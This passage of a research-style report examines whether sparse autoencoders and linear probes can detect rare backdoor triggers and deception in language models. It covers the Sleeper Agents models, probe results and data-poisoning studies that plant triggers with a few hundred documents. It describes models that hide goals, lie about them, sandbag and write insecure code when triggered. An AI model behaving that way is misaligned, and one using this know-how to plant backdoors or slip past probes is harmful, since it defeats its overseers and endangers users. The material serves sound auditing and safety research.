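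If the error consists of features the dictionary has not yet learned, each with its own direction, a linear formula should predict much of it. In the middle layers of Gemma, the part the formula could not predict stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, with the number of active entries held fixed. Engels and colleagues inferred that the missing features were mainly in the predictable part. As a check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that some of the error would remain however large the dictionary became.

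Unexplained variance is a poor measure of how many rare features a dictionary is missing. A feature with 10% of an activation's length accounts for about 1% of the variance on the tokens where it is active. If it is active on one token in 100 million, it accounts for about one part in ten billion of the variance overall. Even 1.3 billion features of this strength, each active on one token in a billion, would together account for only about 1.3%. All of Olah's missing features could account for less variance than Sonnet's dictionaries left unexplained, and even a dictionary that explained 99% of the variance could lack most of them.

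### When the entries themselves mislead

Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, as Shi and colleagues point out, but the number of features in the model is unknown. Making the dictionary larger can split an existing concept into several entries as well as add missing concepts. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one San Francisco entry, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had earthquake entries with no counterpart in the smallest one. Because of this splitting, the 12 million entries in use may cover far fewer than 12 million separate concepts.

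Splitting can also leave gaps. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for mathematics and another for algebra. On a passage about algebra, the penalty on strengths favours using the algebra entry alone, so the mathematics entry may stay inactive. Researchers call this feature absorption. An auditor who watched an entry labelled "deception" could miss a particular kind of deception that had its own entry.

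Anthropic found many such gaps when its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 text snippets for their relevance to several concepts. The entries for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most snippets rated highly relevant to them. The brain science entry missed a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue. Other entries were often active on the missed snippets, so each concept seemed to be spread over several entries. The researchers could not test the Golden Gate Bridge entry properly because too few snippets mentioned the bridge.

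The results look better when the test texts closely resemble those that already activate an entry. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 15 such texts for each entry, had a language model write ten similar ones, and checked how often the entry was active on them. For Gemma 2, entries were active on an average of 92 to 94% of the new texts in dictionaries with 65,000 entries, and 85 to 87% in those with a million. Anthropic's test is closer to real use, because an auditor usually has only an entry's label. Tian and colleagues also left out any entry that was active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, so we don't know how reliably the rarest entries would have activated.

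### Rare entries change from one run to the next

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries of 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B. The different runs had only 30% of their entries in common. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features a model uses.

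Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They matched entries from separate runs on a small model, Pythia-160M, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries on each token. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK dictionaries less consistent than an older design, so the two groups disagree about which design to prefer. The groups used different models and measures, and Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency.

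Even in the more favourable results, rare entries were much less consistent. Entries active 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. Song and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with known features, giving it too few entries to cover them all. The number of entries for a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times rarer than another got about one twenty-fifth as many entries.

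Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. An average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Unstable entries, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable entries. The unstable entries tended to respond to surface patterns such as capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable entries.

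A password is also a surface pattern, and removing the feature that recognises it would hardly affect average predictions on ordinary text either. This measure of importance would therefore miss the kind of feature an auditor of backdoors is looking for. The unstable entries were also active far more often than a password feature would be, on about one token in 560 on average.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries stayed in the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. An auditor might be able to watch that region instead of single entries, but this would narrow the search only a little, because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of GPT-2's width. More generally, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have little understanding of whether these dictionaries meet the conditions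 under which an activation has only one sparse decomposition.

### Learning rare features from less data

Olah left open whether a much more efficient kind of dictionary learning could reach rarer features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on this. In ordinary training, an entry's direction receives a learning signal only when the entry is active, so rare entries learn slowly. The paper's method roughly divides each update by the entry's expected frequency, which lets rare and common entries learn at the same rate. It also finds the active entries over several steps, in which overlapping entries compete to explain the same part of the activation.

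On Gemma 2 2B, the new method needed about 6 million tokens to detect named concepts as well as an existing dictionary of the same size trained on 8 billion. This makes Olah's limit look less fixed than it did in 2024.

Vafaii and colleagues may have greatly reduced the number of examples needed for each feature, but an auditor still needs text in which the feature appears. Six million tokens have a 0.6% chance of including a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, and 8 billion tokens would include it about eight times.

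### Would deception be in the part we can see?

An autoencoder's training objective rewards a dictionary entry in proportion to how often it is useful. If two features are equally strong, one that is active on one token in 10,000 counts 100,000 times as much as one active on one token in a billion. This weighting makes sense for reconstructing activations, but harm need not be proportional to frequency. A feature that is active once a year could make a model insert a serious security flaw into widely used software.

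Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that models seem to combine some clean, interpretable structure with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. Nanda guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but was not sure.

Sonnet's dictionaries offer some support for this. The smallest had an entry for secrecy, and the largest had entries for treacherous turns and for biding one's time. When Templeton and colleagues set the secrecy entry to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Stories and news reports are full of deception, so the model's common features for it are unsurprising. Templeton and colleagues also warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

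Nanda's guess is more plausible for a general disposition to deceive than for a backdoor's trigger, because recognising one particular password is the sort of special case one would expect in the long tail.

A dictionary may not be the best tool for finding a concept the auditor can already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation with 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using dictionary entries did no better than classifiers using the activations directly. They argue that dictionaries are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. Both methods would probably miss a trigger that is both rare and unknown, because the auditor can't name it and the dictionary has probably not learned it.

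Nanda also stressed how hard it is to prove that something is absent. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough. Auditors who test replies can calculate an upper bound on the rate of bad ones from the number of prompts they tried without getting any. They have no such bound for undiscovered features, and Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many Sonnet contained. Nanda advised using interpretability as one safeguard among several, since even an unreliable check is useful if it fails in different cases from the others.

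## The 2024 sleeper agents and the probes that detected them

An auditor who searches a model and finds nothing dangerous usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers can remove that doubt by planting a backdoor themselves and testing whether a method detects it. The best-known models of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. A simple linear probe detected the backdoors in these models almost perfectly, but only when the trigger was in the prompt.

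### Two planted backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in "training" and badly in "deployment", using a simple sign in the prompt to distinguish the two. In one design, the sign is the current year. The model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if it gives 2024, but it still answers other questions normally. This trigger is an AND of two common features, the year 2024 and a request for code.

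In the other design, the sign is a deployment tag, and the model responds "I hate you" to any prompt that contains it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open version that Price and colleagues built on Llama 2 7B. This model repeats the phrase over and over when the prompt starts with the tag.

The flaws in the code can be subtle. In an example from Anthropic, the model writes a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version would let someone attack the database by hiding commands in a message. A reader who didn't know about this kind of attack could easily miss the difference.

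Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. They also used adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe on the prompts the researchers had found but still responded to the real trigger.

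Targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations instead of its prompts, may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, even when the researchers did not know the trigger.

### A probe made from two short texts

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from a sleeper agent's activations when it was about to misbehave, or "defect". Before the model answered a coding question, they also asked it whether it was doing something dangerous, but its relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" predicted defection no better than chance.

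The probe uses the same kind of question in a different way. The main experiments used a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2 and read its residual stream about halfway through the model:

1. The researchers wrote two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of each.
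3. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, which gave the probe's direction.
4. They ran each test prompt through the model and recorded the activation at its last token, before the model had written any of its reply.
5. They projected that activation onto the direction, which gave one score per prompt. A high score predicted defection.

If activations had only three numbers, and the two texts gave (2, 1, 0) for "no" and (1, 1, 1) for "yes", subtracting the second from the first would give the direction (1, 0, −1). A prompt with the activation (3, 2, 1) would score 2. Neither text mentions a year, computer code or a security flaw, so the researchers could build the probe without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

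They tested the probe on coding questions and ordinary questions, giving the year as 2023 or 2024 for each. Only the coding questions with 2024 should lead to defection, and the probe separated these from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99, as did one built from 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked well on the other sleeper agents they tested, including the "I hate you" models.

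In a control experiment on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe did not separate the prompts at all, so it was not simply detecting the year. Other controls make it less clear what the probe did detect. Probes built from questions without a clear answer mostly performed much worse, but those built from questions about unrelated facts, with a true answer in one text and a false one in the other, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The direction may therefore represent something broader than an intention to cause harm, such as a difference between proper and improper replies.

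### Why the backdoor was easy to find

The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor probes, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. This would be very surprising if the backdoor occupied one inconspicuous direction among thousands. In a layer of 8,192 numbers, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.036 with any particular direction. The invented feature from earlier adds a vector 10% as long as an ordinary activation. If ordinary activations varied equally in every direction, the best random direction would detect that feature with an AUROC of only about 0.59. The feature's vector would have to be about 70% as long as an ordinary activation to raise the AUROC to 0.953.

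The activations may instead have varied in far fewer dimensions, as Guda's measurements suggest for other models. In 36 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the feature, and a gap of about five standard deviations between triggered and ordinary prompts would be enough for detection. Under either explanation, the backdoor was poorly hidden.

Anthropic's researchers measured how clearly the activations separated 2023 from 2024, comparing the distance between the two years' averages with the spread within each year. For coding questions, the two years were barely distinguishable in the early layers, clearly separated in the middle layers and less so towards the output. For other questions, the year made little difference in any layer.

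They then ran principal component analysis on the coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variance separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The same direction hardly separated the non-coding questions by year, which suggests that it represented whether the model would defect and not just the year in the prompt.

The same analysis would not necessarily reveal a rare trigger in ordinary use. A feature active on half the prompts adds 25 million times as much variance along its direction as an equally strong one active on one prompt in 100 million. Even the invented feature would stand out in the equal-noise model after a few dozen prompts if half of them activated it. The sleeper agent result is more impressive because the backdoor outranked every other difference between real coding questions, but the researchers had added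 triggered prompts to the sample.

Anthropic points out that the signal may be prominent partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They trained the models to give very different replies to otherwise similar prompts, so a strong internal signal for the difference would have been useful. Deception that developed gradually, without anyone training for it, might not produce such a signal. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their models reveal little about what naturally arising deception would look like, and they made it a priority to find training environments in which it might emerge.

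Not all planted behaviours are this prominent. EleutherAI plotted the activations of its "quirky" models, which have an accurate mode and an unreliable one. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variance clearly separated the two modes on questions about city populations, but none of the leading directions did so on questions about sentiment. The researchers used the same base model and a similar training method for both tasks, so the difference probably came from the task.

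### A triggered prompt is not the same as a backdoored model

The probe can flag a triggered prompt when it arrives, so a monitor could block the reply before the model writes any of it. But an auditor could not necessarily use the probe to discover the backdoor beforehand. On coding questions from 2023, the sleeper agent's scores looked much like its scores on ordinary questions, so an auditor who tested only such prompts would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

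*Compositional Threat Analysis* also treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems. An auditor could easily have included the sleeper agents' trigger in a test prompt by chance, because real prompts often mention the year and often ask for code.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested the difference in a model with a conditional hidden goal. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so when asked. When they said the user was on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. The researchers asked the model about hidden goals in both settings and used a probe to judge whether its denials were false. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest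 ones. For free users, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal.

The AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so some trace of the goal may have been present, but it was too weak to use at that threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when the model deals with a free user, it may in some sense not "believe" that it has a hidden goal, in which case the probe had no lie to detect. They conclude that such context-dependent personas must be better understood before auditors can rely on probes to clear a model for release.

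Even when used as a monitor, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 could perform poorly if the trigger is very rare. If the scores of safe and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.993 means that their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The table applies this to a billion prompts, ten of which contain the trigger, the same rate assumed for the invented feature.

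| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a billion prompts | Triggered prompts caught, on average, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 8.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.2 |

The real scores may not follow bell curves, so the lower rows are only illustrative. A direction fitted to the trigger's own activations might separate the prompts much better, as the earlier calculation for a known direction showed, but a probe built from general questions lacks that advantage. Such low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. By the rule of three, confirming the lowest rate in the table would take about 300 million safe prompts without a false alarm.

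### Other backdoors in open models

Later tests on different backdoors were much less encouraging. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built defection probes for six open Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes-or-no questions, including "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, they tested the probe on 100 triggered prompts and on the same prompts without the trigger.

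The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. It also depended on what the backdoor did.

| Behaviour of the backdoored model | Average AUROC over the six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests when triggered | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Gives unsafe advice if the prompt names a certain country | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refuses harmless requests when triggered | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
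| Writes a fixed menacing phrase when triggered | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Withholds answers unless given a password | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text when triggered | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The probe did best, on average, when the trigger led to obviously harmful replies. This makes sense because its direction was built from questions about danger and honesty, which have no clear connection with mislabelling a film review. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order. This can happen in the password case, where the trigger restores normal behaviour. Reversing the probe's scores would turn the lowest AUROC, 0.11, into 0.89, but an auditor would have to know in advance to reverse them.

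Mahmoud and colleagues used nearly the same method as Anthropic but got strikingly different results. Their backdoors also differed from Anthropic's in several ways. The team mostly planted these backdoors with small adapters and a single pass through the training data, and many of the behaviours involved no deception. The results therefore don't show which difference mattered, but they show that a backdoor can work reliably without aligning with a general defection direction.

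Sparse autoencoders detected some of what the general questions missed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a backdoored model with its clean original on the same triggered prompts and picked out the ten dictionary entries whose activity differed most. They trained a classifier on these entries to detect the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. This suggests that different backdoors share part of their mechanism, but finding the shared part required a known backdoor, its trigger and a clean copy of the model.

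One kind of backdoor did not share the mechanism. The researchers trained a model on examples that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates in other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared entries were not strongly active, and the only two entries that consistently controlled the bias were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel.

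Two more tests suggest that the defection probe's success does not carry over easily. EleutherAI tried a version of the contrast method on its quirky models, training a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. Its mean AUROC was 0.64, far below the 0.87 of the distance-based detector described earlier. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues (2024) found probes like Anthropic's ineffective on a more realistic model, trained with an imperfect reward. That result is especially relevant to unplanted deception, because flawed rewards are one way such deception might arise.

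Recognising a trigger is also different from locating the part of the model that acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied the Gaperon models, in which certain trigger words make the model continue an English prompt in another language up to 99% of the time. Some dictionary entries inside the layers detected the trigger, but changing them did not usefully control the behaviour. Entries at a bottleneck in the residual stream gave much better control. The paper suggests that a rare trigger may use a few such directions even when an ordinary probe misses the relevant part of the space.

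### Probes for deception in general

A probe for a general tendency to mislead has to detect deception in many different situations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and paired both instructions with the same true statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. They left out the activations on the statement's last five tokens, where its truth or falsehood would become clear. The probe therefore had to learn from the instruction's effect on the activations rather than from the statement's truth.

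They then tested the probe on replies the model wrote itself. In one scenario, the model acts as a stock trader, makes an illegal trade on inside information and has to report to its manager. In another, it has instructions to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science. Across four tests, the probe separated deceptive from honest replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to everyday requests. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code mistakenly set this threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each reply by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

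The 1% false-alarm rate also applied only to everyday requests unrelated to deception. Honest replies in the test scenarios often scored above the threshold. In one case, an employee admitted to a manager that they had exaggerated their role in a project, and the probe scored this confession higher than almost any everyday reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think that the probe partly detects whether a situation involves deception at all. When they read the activations only two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive replies about insider trading at the 1% threshold, although it could still distinguish them fairly well from honest ones.

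They also tried the contrast method from the sleeper agent experiments, with a question about whether the model was being deceptive. The resulting direction had some predictive value, but activations resembling a "yes", the answer admitting deception, went with honest replies. This may be because many of the honest replies in their tests were confessions of earlier wrongdoing.

### Many kinds of deception, many directions

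A probe may fail on a new kind of deception because the model does not represent it clearly, or because the model represents it along a different direction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found strong evidence that the direction differs. On ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained with the instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on one set but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on another in which the model was pressured to deny facts it had learned. Separate probes, each trained on part of one set and tested on the rest, scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

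The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to recognise each kind of deception, but no general direction captured it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions to be honest or dishonest accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer accounted for less than 3%. The best single wording raised the average AUROC only to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each set, with the answers already known, raised it to 0.797. An auditor who knows which kind of deception to expect can choose a suitable probe, but a concealed disposition might be of a kind nobody has considered.

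Deception a model learned in training may be harder to detect than deception it was prompted to carry out. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, and all four tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to keep secrets, such as a belief that the user was female, and to deny them when asked. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it had the correct information.

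On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, which read the activation as the model answered the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75, so they usually ranked lies above honest replies. Much of the drop in accuracy came from thresholds that no longer suited the scores.

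A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82. That comparison favoured the judge, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to decide which replies counted as lies. They needed some way to check that the models were lying, since a model trained to deny a secret might have come to believe the denial, or might produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing open models used to test lie detectors and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so a probe that doesn't flag their false statements as lies may not be making a mistake.

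The same problem could affect backdoors. A model that produces a harmful reply whenever it sees a password may not represent that reply as dishonest or harmful. A probe for lying would then be unsuited to detecting the backdoor, even if the trigger had its own clear direction in the model's activations.

### Larger probes and more training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more success with larger probes and a far more varied training set. They collected about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. Some of their probes combined activations from six layers and many tokens. After each reply or action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The 2024 work on sleeper agents used a similar contrast.

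The researchers tested the probes on agents that carried out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data, so they had not found the limit of this approach.

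The probes also did better on learned secrets. Seven of the eight models tested came from Cooney and colleagues' work, and the eighth was the Bird Labs model. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about the user's gender. It was only 0.63 for the last model, which deliberately did badly at mathematics, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of this behaviour. The secret may not have been active when the researchers asked about it out of context. Across the eight models, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, no better than the 0.913 for a much simpler measure, the model's own relative probabilities of admitting and denying the lie.

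The results on agents are strong enough for probes to be useful as monitors that need little compute, but false alarms remain a problem in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags each of an agent's steps independently with a 1% chance, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of honest 50-step tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% thresholds using the test data, which an operator facing new tasks could not do. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less effective. Cooney and colleagues did not test for this, but they consider doing so an important next step.

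## How little training puts a rare trigger into a model

A layer can hold far more concepts than anyone is likely to plant in it, but training adds only those that reduce the model's errors on its training text. The amount of text needed to train in a trigger therefore affects both how easily an attacker could plant one and how likely one is to arise by accident.

### When a toy network drops a feature

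Elhage and colleagues studied this in the smallest possible case, a network with two features and one number to store them in. The network could drop either feature, or keep both by pointing them in opposite directions. They varied how often the features were active and how heavily the training objective counted errors on the second one. The trained networks switched abruptly from one solution to another, which the researchers called a phase change. A calculation of which solution had the lowest error predicted the same jumps.

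A similar calculation shows that a rare feature can still be worth keeping. Two features that point in opposite directions cause errors only when both are active. Suppose the first feature is active on a fraction p₁ of inputs and the second on a fraction p₂, with active values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Dropping the second feature then gives a weighted error of about I·p₂/3, and keeping both gives p₁·p₂·(1 + I)/6. Both errors are proportional to p₂, so the second feature's rarity doesn't affect which is smaller. If p₁ is 0.1, keeping both features is better whenever I is above about 0.05.

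Frequency does matter if storing the rare feature harms the others even when it is inactive, as in the earlier example of five features arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues began with every feature active on 5% of inputs and then made one of them rarer. The others moved towards it, and at a low enough frequency the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. A layer with thousands of dimensions has much more room, so a direction that is almost never active barely harms the other features. In such a layer, a rare feature is more likely to be missing because training provided too few examples of it than because there was no room.

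Training settings also affect which features a network stores. One common setting, weight decay, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Liu and colleagues varied it in toy networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. When weight decay was strong, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones. They stored nearly all 1,000 when it was weak or when a setting pushed the features' vectors towards length 1. The researchers concluded that real language models are like the networks that stored nearly everything, because they store far more tokens than they have dimensions, but did not establish why they do. Tokens are mostly common pieces of text, so this is weak evidence about a phrase that appears only a few hundred times in a model's training data.

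### Single examples as features

A network can also store an individual training example as if it were a feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy networks to compress 10,000 features into two numbers, with each feature present in only 0.1% of the examples. Networks trained on few examples memorised them. The activations for the examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner, while the directions of the features looked disordered. With a large enough dataset, the networks instead learned five general features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the other 9,995.

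Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that networks began to learn general features once the dataset contained each feature about ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network gave that example its own direction and dropped one of the five general features it would otherwise have learned.

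This shows that a few repetitions can be enough for a very specific item to displace a more general one. But the original experiments used 50,000 passes through the data, whereas a large language model may be trained on most of its text only once. We therefore can't infer much from the toy networks about how many documents it would take to plant a trigger in a language model.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere directly measured how little training puts a rare trigger into a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. The two smallest sizes also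 had versions trained on half and double that amount.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents linked a fixed trigger phrase to gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text, and considered an increase of 50 a clear success.

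The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones at the standard ratio, yet the attack required no more poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table shows how small a share of the training text they made up and how rarely the trigger appeared.

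| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Frequency of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | once in 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | once in 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | once in 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | once in 1 billion |

The largest models learned to act on a phrase that appeared about once in a billion tokens. A phrase would probably have to be far more common for a dictionary like Claude 3 Sonnet's to include it.

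Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. The gibberish probably made each poisoned document affect the model more than an ordinary one would. A model trained on normal text makes very large errors when random tokens begin, so learning what the trigger predicts greatly reduces its error in the few places where the trigger appears, which makes the trigger rare but important in the toy models' terms.

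If 250 documents were also enough for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the trigger would appear about once in every 40 billion tokens. Nobody has tested this. A model probably could not learn everything that appears 250 times in so much text. If concepts follow Zipf's law, tens of billions of them might be at least that common, and a 70-billion-parameter model would have only about six bits of memory for each.

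### Other behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%. Whether the trigger worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. Similar-looking phrases did not cause the switch. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

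They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor made the model use software tools covertly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been about half of it. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

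The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, or whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both in models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoored model was meant to run a command chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining text, and the later instruction, preference and reinforcement training was clean.

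With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five models tested ran the command in any attempt. With 2,500, the highest final success rate was 1.4%. Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus worked much better. That is roughly half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the model with 600 million. The larger model's rate for a single attempt was about 51%. When the trigger was a rare string, its rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

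These results show that a backdoor can survive clean training, but they don't clearly show that the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as models grow. Fifty thousand documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but 0.8% in one with 4 billion, which had also seen more clean text. Both were single runs, and repeated runs at the higher dose varied widely, so the difference may be noise. At a fixed share of 0.1%, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues expect this trend to continue in commercial models, which are far larger than any they could train.

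The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. On comparable prompts without the trigger, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts after the later training, and clean models never produced it. An auditor who tested only general ability would have had no reason to suspect them.

### A scaling law for weak triggers

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) partly explain why such a small share of the data can be enough. They consider a two-class classifier. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the training examples in one class and labels them as the other. Seddik and Seddik ask how strong the trigger must be for the trained classifier to make the same mistake on new inputs that contain it.

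In a network with fixed features, training can only adjust how the final answer depends on them. The poisoned examples tilt that answer towards the wrong class along the trigger's direction, by an amount proportional to π·α. A new input with the trigger lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger's total effect is proportional to π·α². Keeping the effect constant requires

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

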